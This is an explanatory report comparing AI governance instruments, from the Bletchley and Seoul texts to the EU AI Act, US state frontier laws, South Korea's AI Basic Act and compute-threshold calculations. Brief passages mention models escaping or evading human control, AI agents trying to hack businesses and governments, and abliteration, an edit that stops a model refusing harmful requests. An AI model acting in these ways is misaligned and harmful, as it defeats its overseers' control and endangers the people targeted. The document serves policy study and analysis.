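# International and Regional Rules for Frontier and High-Risk AI Compared

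## The instruments and their legal force

Before 2023, most rules written specifically for AI were statements of principle. Since then, governments have added summit declarations, voluntary codes for companies, a treaty and a growing number of binding laws in the European Union, three American states, South Korea, Japan, China and Vietnam. These instruments differ in what they regulate, and even more in whether and how they can be enforced against companies that ignore them.

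### Capable models and risky uses

Some rules regulate AI according to its use, such as choosing whom to interview for a job or deciding who gets a loan. A mistake can harm an applicant whether the software runs on the most advanced model or a formula from the 1990s, so these rules are based mainly on a system's purpose rather than its capability. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls such systems "high-risk". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* of the EU, South Korean and Japanese laws lists eight areas in which a system can be high-risk under the Act, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. The category also includes AI that serves as a safety part of a product. South Korea's similar category, "high-impact AI", covers areas including loan screening, pupil evaluation, drinking water and nuclear materials.

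Other rules apply to the model itself. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and it has no single purpose for legislators to list. Rules for approved uses, such as hiring or credit, would also miss some of the harms that worry governments most. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, summarises the dangers that the American and European frontier rules cover: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that escape the control of the people who run them. Usually only the company that trains a model can test for these dangers before release, so the duties fall on that company. Legislators cannot know a model's abilities in advance, so most use the amount of computation that went into training as a rough stand-in, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer).

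A law that covers only frontier models or only high-risk uses leaves out harms that the other kind of law could address. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover only frontier models, so they don't help a job applicant rejected by a crude CV filter. Vietnam's heavier duties apply only to systems on an official list of high-risk uses, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins (2026). The EU and South Korea each cover both in one act. The EU regulates high-risk systems and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products, with an upper tier for "GPAI models with systemic risk". South Korea adds separate safety duties for very large models. Japan's AI Promotion Act has no risk tiers.

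### Provider, downstream provider and deployer

Suppose an AI company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A small software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain buys the tool to hire Christmas staff.

The AI company is the provider of the model because it developed the model and put it on the market under its own name. The software firm is a downstream provider because its product runs on another company's model. It is also the provider of the ranking tool, which is a high-risk system. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the tool in its own work. The low-ranked applicant has no duties under any of these laws, and the rules on hiring systems exist to protect applicants.

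A company's role depends on what it does, so one company can hold several roles. If the AI company sold its own ranking tool, it would be the provider of both the model and the system. A company can also become a provider by altering a product. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one replaces the original provider of that system. The original provider usually still has to hand over documentation and give technical access.

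The laws use different terms for the companies they regulate. The American state laws use "developers" and place no duties on a company that only uses AI, such as a supermarket chain. South Korea's term, "AI business operator", covers both companies that supply AI and companies that sell products or services using it.

### From declarations to binding law

A declaration has the least legal force. Governments agree on a text, often at a summit, and sign it, but no court can enforce it and no company is a party to it. The best-known example in this field is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Recommendations from international organisations work in much the same way. All 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and eight other states back its recommendation on AI, but Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that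 it addresses governments and commits them only to make their best efforts. The 193 countries that back UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics also made only a political commitment.

Company commitments are promises that firms make themselves. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which accompanied the Seoul summit of May 2024, leading developers promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks, which are written plans for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from their models. Governments write codes of conduct and invite companies to follow them, as the G7 countries did with their Hiroshima code in October 2023. The two differ little in law. A company that breaks its word risks embarrassment, and perhaps legal trouble under general rules against misleading the public.

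The three American state laws require large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and make those frameworks legally enforceable. METR notes that under California's law, a developer that departs from its published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, is a treaty and so binds states rather than companies. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Article 1(2) requires each party to adopt or maintain laws or other measures that give effect to the convention. The convention contains no provision for fining a company or ordering a model off the market. For private companies, parties can either apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen direct application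 and Ukraine other measures, while the EU has declared that it will meet the obligation through the AI Act. A company in Paris would therefore encounter the treaty only through the AI Act, which it already has to obey.

The Council of Europe calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty in the field. This fairly describes the type of document, but the treaty does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to DailyAI's *First international treaty signed to align AI with human rights* (2024). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* entry lists 21 signatures and one ratification by October 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but it is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The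 treaty cannot enter into force until three months after the fifth ratification, which rules out any date before 2027. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have signed, but signing without ratifying does not oblige them to carry out the convention.

A statute directly binds people and companies within the legislature's jurisdiction, which often extends abroad. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, applies to activities in other countries if they affect the Korean market or Korean users. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. The binding rules that METR lists for developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are three US state laws and the EU AI Act.

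Some statutes bind companies less than lower-ranking rules do. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, but it mostly instructs the government to draw up plans and guidelines and asks businesses to cooperate. It contains no penalties, and the only sanction the Future of Privacy Forum finds in it is a "name and shame" mechanism. For a company in Japan, the Act is closer to the Hiroshima code than to SB 53. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments issued China's main rules on generative AI as administrative measures, which rank below statutes. Companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public must still comply with them.

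An EU regulation works like a statute for 27 countries at once. A directive, the EU's other main form of law, sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws. A regulation applies directly to private companies as well as governments, and Golpayegani and colleagues add that individuals can rely on it in ordinary national courts. They also write that a regulation needs no further implementing measures from member states, but this is not quite true of the AI Act, because Article 99 leaves each country to set penalties for many of the Act's duties. The same paper describes the Act as the first legally binding instrument on AI, which is true only among international bodies, since China's measures on generative AI took effect a year earlier.

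The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is voluntary, but it supports binding duties. The AI Act requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks, in rather general terms, and the Code sets out in detail what a provider can do to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so under Article 55 of the Act it must still show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

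The Commission also influences the Code's value. Article 56, in its 2026 wording, requires it to assess whether codes of practice cover the Act's obligations for general-purpose models and to publish that assessment.

### The main instruments and their dates

The table runs roughly from the weakest legal force to the strongest, and shows the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Adopted | In force | Whom it binds | Legal force |
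|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Not applicable | Signing governments, politically | Declaration |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Not applicable | Signing companies, by their own word | Company commitment |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | Not applicable | Nobody; addresses developers of advanced AI | Voluntary code |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened for signature 5 September 2024 | Not in force | States and the EU, once they ratify | Treaty |
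| Japan, AI Promotion Act | May 2025 | June 2025; fully from September 2025 | Mainly the government; businesses must cooperate | Statute without penalties |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI services | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Companies offering such services to the public in China | Binding administrative rules |
| China, measures on labelling AI-generated content | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Online services that generate or spread such content | Binding administrative rules |
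| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | Developers, suppliers and deployers | Statute |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | AI business operators, including foreign ones | Statute with an enforcement decree |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | State statute |
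| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | State statute |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | State statute |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Signatories expected to comply from August 2025 | Providers that sign | Voluntary, but shows compliance with the AI Act |
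| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | August 2024, with duties in stages | Providers and deployers of AI on the EU market or in use there | EU regulation |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | 8 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | The same companies, by amending the AI Act | EU regulation |

The date in the third column is often a poor guide to when a company first faces enforcement. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The European Union's Omnibus then moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

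South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with 260 votes in favour, according to Seoulz's *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act* (2026), and the law took effect together with its enforcement decree. But the ministry in charge has put off most investigations and fines for at least a year. The exception is cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or violations of human rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. Illinois is phasing in its rules, and those on safety frameworks and yearly independent audits do not apply until 1 January 2028.

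Vietnam gives most companies whose AI systems were already running until 1 March 2027 to comply with its new AI law, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026). The official list of high-risk systems, on which the heavier duties depend, took effect only on 15 August 2026. Lawyers also disagree about whether the new law replaces the AI rules in an earlier law on the digital technology industry. Baker McKenzie wrote that it replaces them entirely, while Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as continuing to apply alongside it. A company that sells AI in Vietnam would be wise to check both laws.

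## What declarations, voluntary codes and the treaty ask

Only two sentences in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) are directly about the companies that build frontier models. The signatories say these companies have "a particularly strong responsibility" to make their systems safe, through testing and "other appropriate measures", and encourage openness about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration does not specify which tests to run, when to run them, or what result should stop a release. Later international texts address some of these questions, mostly by asking companies to write down their own answers.

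### The summit declarations

The Bletchley Declaration was unusual mainly for its backers, who included both the United States and China. Twenty-eight countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". New Zealand joined in October 2024, but Russia has not. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to adopt policies in proportion to them. Their approaches could differ according to "national circumstances", so no country had to change a law.

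The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more specific plans with fewer countries. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU as supporters of the main declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed a second text. China joined neither. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ministers wanted to develop shared risk thresholds, which would define when a model's abilities pose a "severe" risk. Examples included helping someone acquire a biological weapon and evading human oversight.

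The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. TVC News reports that the Paris summit "went the other way" and that Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity". The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) covered digital public goods, technical help for poorer countries and, for the first time at one of these summits, energy. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, Olson complained that a reader "had to squint" to find anything about safety in the statement's 799 words.

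Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists 58 countries, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, as signatories of the Paris AI summit agreement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign this time, for almost opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back, while the British government found the text too vague on global governance and national security.

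India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the change of name from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" as a sign that governments had lost interest in safety. More than 85 countries and international organisations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration. It mainly covers access to AI, skills, economic growth and energy efficiency. On safety, it offers a voluntary collection of shared tools and benchmarks, the Trusted AI Commons, and it places no duties on developers. Several companies separately promised at the summit to publish anonymised findings about how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages.

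### The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code

The most detailed promises at the Seoul summit came from companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai signed although China did not join the summit's declarations. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that other companies had signed by February 2025, and CSIS puts the total at 20. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on the list.

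*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, sorts companies' promises into three outcomes. To manage risk, a company assesses its models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It then sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explains how it will stay below them. For internal accountability, it assigns roles and provides enough resources. To be open, it publishes its safety framework, but may leave out details that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

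Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* describes a pledge not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot mitigate the risks. This pledge could, in principle, stop a product, but each company chooses its own thresholds. A company with a very high threshold can keep the pledge without ever delaying a release, while a more cautious competitor may have to hold back a similar model. The shared thresholds that ministers planned for Paris would have reduced this difference.

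The G7's Hiroshima code covers more subjects. Under its eleven actions, developers of the most advanced systems should test them internally and with independent outsiders, watch for misuse after release, and publish each system's capabilities and limits. They should also share information about incidents, protect model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves), and mark AI-generated content where technically feasible. A separate action covers personal data and intellectual property. The code rules out systems that pose unacceptable risks to safety or human rights, but it gives developers no criteria for identifying them.

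Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Organisations answer a standard questionnaire about their practices. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare how companies describe their testing, but it doesn't check whether the answers are accurate. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Japanese technology and telecoms groups.

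### The Paris Call of November 2026

By late 2026 governments had a more pressing reason to return to safety. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that AI agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. On 9 November French president Emmanuel Macron convened a remote meeting where governments and companies backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

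The published lists of signatories differ slightly. BetaKit counted six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish report based on a Canadian announcement, gives the same totals and adds four civil society groups. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The call is open to new signatories, which may explain the extra governments but not the missing company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

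The verbs in the text show how much the developers accepted. They "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. But they only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They "recognize" the importance of real-time monitoring for new capabilities and of reporting lines that protect a company's own researchers.

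Developers promise to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under the second condition, a company that admits few outside testers could argue that it already complies. Yet an earlier passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the call creates no body that could resolve the conflict.

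The call goes further on shutdown than recent American legislation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

Governments, too, promised to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, a subject that CSIS found missing from the Seoul commitments. Together with developers and researchers, they will work on a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests that comparable results would help the public judge models without relying on the cryptic warnings that companies issue about their own.

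The plans for incident reports are less definite. Signatories recognise the value of common incident categories and early warnings, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Many countries have few reporting arrangements that such a mechanism could connect. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

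The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. A signatory government therefore doesn't have to copy the EU's rules or write any binding rules.

The table compares the four texts that address developers most directly.

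| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima code | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A general responsibility to test | Before deployment; during training where appropriate | Internal and independent external testing | Independent evaluation where appropriate |
| Limits on risk | None | Each company sets its own | General ban on unacceptable risks | No common limits |
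| Publication | Encourages openness about plans | Safety framework, with exceptions | Capabilities, limits and governance policies | Capabilities, limits and known risks |
| Incidents | Not covered | No specific reporting duty | Share information and report | Share timely information; details undecided |
| Stopping a model | Not covered | No development or deployment if risks stay above the company's threshold | No specific procedure | Shutdown mechanisms, including in training |

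### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's treaty is based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as technology-neutral, and it contains no computing threshold or separate category for frontier models. It mainly addresses whether an AI system could violate people's rights or damage democratic institutions, and what a person can do about it.

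Each party to the treaty must ensure that AI activities respect principles including human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability. It also needs ways to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and for some uses it may need to consider a moratorium or ban. If an AI system used in a decision about welfare benefits significantly affects the claimant's rights, for example, the authority should keep enough information about the system for the claimant to challenge the decision. The claimant must also have a real opportunity to complain to a competent body. Where the context calls for it, people dealing with an AI system should be told that it is not human.

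The treaty's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state chooses how to cover other private companies, so two countries that join the treaty can place quite different obligations on a recruitment company.

The convention has broad exceptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with applicable international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also generally does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exception excludes much of a frontier developer's work before release, which is where the Paris Call's shutdown promise would apply.

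Once the treaty is in force, every party must report on its measures to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes. It cannot fine a government, and the treaty creates no new international court for individuals' complaints. Each party must also have an independent domestic oversight body with enough powers and resources to do its job. As of October 2026, only the EU's ratification is on record, so reporting has not begun.

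### The United Nations and the proposals of November 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of the evidence on risks and opportunities. The summary should inform policy without prescribing it. Governments and others can discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Neither can impose rules on a state or inspect a company, so their influence depends on persuading governments to act.

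On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to go further and develop a global framework for managing AI risks within twelve months, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Member states would still have to negotiate the framework and decide what powers the overseer would have.

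The United Kingdom wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to advance a proposed "Manchester Compact". The compact, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call, but an agreement that both accept could easily end up closer to the New Delhi Declaration than to what Guterres wants. EU ministers also called for a global safety pact at the start of December, according to BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*.

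### Whether companies keep their promises

At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised. Less than six months had passed since the summit, so this is evidence of delay more than of refusal. CSIS notes that by mid-2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

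The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, which tracks these documents, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. All twelve had signed in Seoul, so eight of the 20 signatories were still missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline. The count shows that a policy exists, but it is little evidence of whether the thresholds are sensible or whether staff follow them when a release is due.

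The Seoul commitments require public transparency but set no date for publishing each model's test results, and no official body has the job of deciding whether a company has kept its commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, a summary of the model's testing and limits, some weeks later. In an open letter, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

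*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) is a broader study of a different set of promises, which companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. It scores the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Those zeros may exaggerate the failure, because a company can protect its weights well without describing its security in public, but they do show that outsiders had almost no means of checking.

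The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from AI, assesses companies' safety practices in general, so a poor grade does not prove that a company broke a promise. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public material and a company survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. The grades suggest that a developer can sign the main commitments and still fall well short of what these experts consider adequate.

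Evidence on the Hiroshima code comes mostly from companies' own accounts. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) analyses the first 20 reports from participants. Large technology companies generally described more developed methods for testing and managing risk than smaller organisations did, while tools for marking AI-generated content were still at an early stage. Participants volunteered and described their own practices, so the reports can't be used to calculate a compliance rate for the industry.

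Later figures will be harder to interpret. Now that SB 53 is in force, a company that publishes a framework may be doing so more to avoid a fine than to honor any commitment it made in Seoul.

### The case against voluntary texts, and the reply

Critics mostly object to the lack of consequences. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the content of the Paris Call was fine, but that such a text "will never work" without regulators to follow up. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA also said the call lacks enforcement. After the 2025 summit, Olson quoted the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, who wanted governments to turn the Bletchley and Seoul promises into mandatory safety tests with published results. Olson also wanted a deadline for binding international law and capability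 levels that would trigger further audits.

The compliance record partly supports this argument, especially for promises that require companies to give outsiders access. Publishing a framework is relatively easy for a company, but giving a government early access to a model can delay a launch or reveal an embarrassing weakness. At least in 2024, companies were slower to give that access than to publish frameworks.

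Defenders of voluntary commitments can point out that some commitments later became law. CSIS compared the Seoul commitments with six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine included a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and publication. Companies had accepted all four elements in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53. No court could enforce the Seoul commitments at the time, but SB 53 now sets similar requirements, backed by fines, in the state where several of the largest developers are based.

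But lawmakers did not adopt everything. CSIS ranks the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine, and finds that the state bills that succeeded were modest and mirrored what industry already did. SB 53 does not turn the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous into a general rule, and it sets no common level of risk at which a developer must stop. The ministers in Seoul had planned to work out such levels together, but the Paris Call, two and a half years later, contains none.

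## Which developers and systems are covered

The laws cover high-risk systems based on how they are used, and models mainly based on how much computation was used to train them. The EU's lowest computation threshold for models is one-thousandth of the American one, so a developer can have many duties under EU law for a model that California's law doesn't cover.

### The EU's two tiers

A company can't easily check whether its model "displays significant generality", as the AI Act requires of a GPAI model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a threshold for training compute. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training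 adjusts) on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

The compute threshold is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose. A smaller model that performs many different tasks well is general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

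A GPAI model belongs to the upper tier, "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities"). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Omnibus did not change this threshold.

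The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate their computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total before the main training run starts. A notification can therefore arrive months before there is a finished model to test.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It has the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished. The Commission then considers how the model compares with the current frontier, including how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards don't help the provider's case at this stage, because the Commission believes a risky model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks. The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission decides. If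 it accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of these concerns compute. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

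The same paper argues that a model must have high-impact capabilities and also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. The guidelines let a provider argue that a very capable model poses no such risk. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof, which the guidelines place on the provider.

### The American states and South Korea

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a figure that CSIS traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins training a model of that size, even if it has released nothing. It becomes a "large" frontier developer, which carries most of the duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with little revenue of its own can therefore count as large if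 it belongs to a large corporate group. An independent start-up could raise billions from investors to train such a model and stay in the lighter tier until its annual revenue passes $500 million.

None of the three state laws has a procedure like the EU's for rebuttal or designation. Unless the definition changes, whether a model is above the threshold determines whether it is covered, however capable or dangerous it is. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions before January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. New York gives its regulator some rulemaking power and, unlike California, exempts accredited universities for academic research.

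South Korea's enforcement decree also sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for its special safety duties, but a system must also use the most advanced AI technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A company whose system exceeds the compute threshold can therefore dispute whether the Korean duties apply at all, whereas in the EU, exceeding the threshold means a company is covered unless it can show that it shouldn't be.

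Most other countries have no comparable line. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in its sample did not define general-purpose AI.

### What counts towards the total

After pre-training a model on a huge body of text, the developer may fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

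The EU guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning, but they cover it because they count any computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters. They are less clear about the computation used to generate the model's attempts, which can be a large share of the total. The closest rule concerns synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. Attempts at a reinforcement learning task are similar enough that a cautious provider would count those too.

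Developers can leave out of their compute totals safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of separate "reward models" that score answers. They can also leave out the training of a parent model in distillation, a technique for teaching a small model to imitate a large one. This last exclusion is generous, because a company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent, distil much of its ability into a model that stays below 10^25 FLOP, and sell only the small one. It would still have to count the compute used to generate any private training data from the parent.

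The count also continues after release. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an update can take a released model over the threshold. Other companies that modify a model are subject to a different test.

### A worked example

For standard "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), the usual estimate of training compute is

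C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and training needs about four more to work out how to correct it.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

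This is 3.6 times the EU's upper threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30% in a provider's estimate, which gives a range of roughly 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25. The whole range falls between the two thresholds.

A developer can check the result against its hardware use with the guidelines' second formula, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed actually used. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second each would take about 66 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

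The model would pass the EU's upper threshold after 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through pre-training. To reach 10^26 FLOP, it would need about 42 trillion tokens, or later training that used nearly twice as much computation as the original run. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, using the full parameter count in the formula would greatly overestimate the computation.

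| Rule | Compute line | Other tests | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GPAI model | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Wide range of tasks; generates language, or images or video from text | Covered |
| EU, GPAI model with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Provider may rebut; Commission may designate smaller models | Presumed covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue for the stricter tier | Not covered |
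| South Korea, special safety duties | 10^26 FLOP | Most advanced technology; broad and serious risk | Not covered |

### How many models pass each line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. It uses parameter counts, data and hardware where developers publish them, and otherwise infers compute from benchmark scores, so some of the 33 could be below that threshold.

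*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 30 for April 2025, with only two publicly available models above 10^26. Both numbers are almost certainly higher now. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU line in the following months.

Many more models exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models known to exceed it by October 2024, plus 94 that probably did. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

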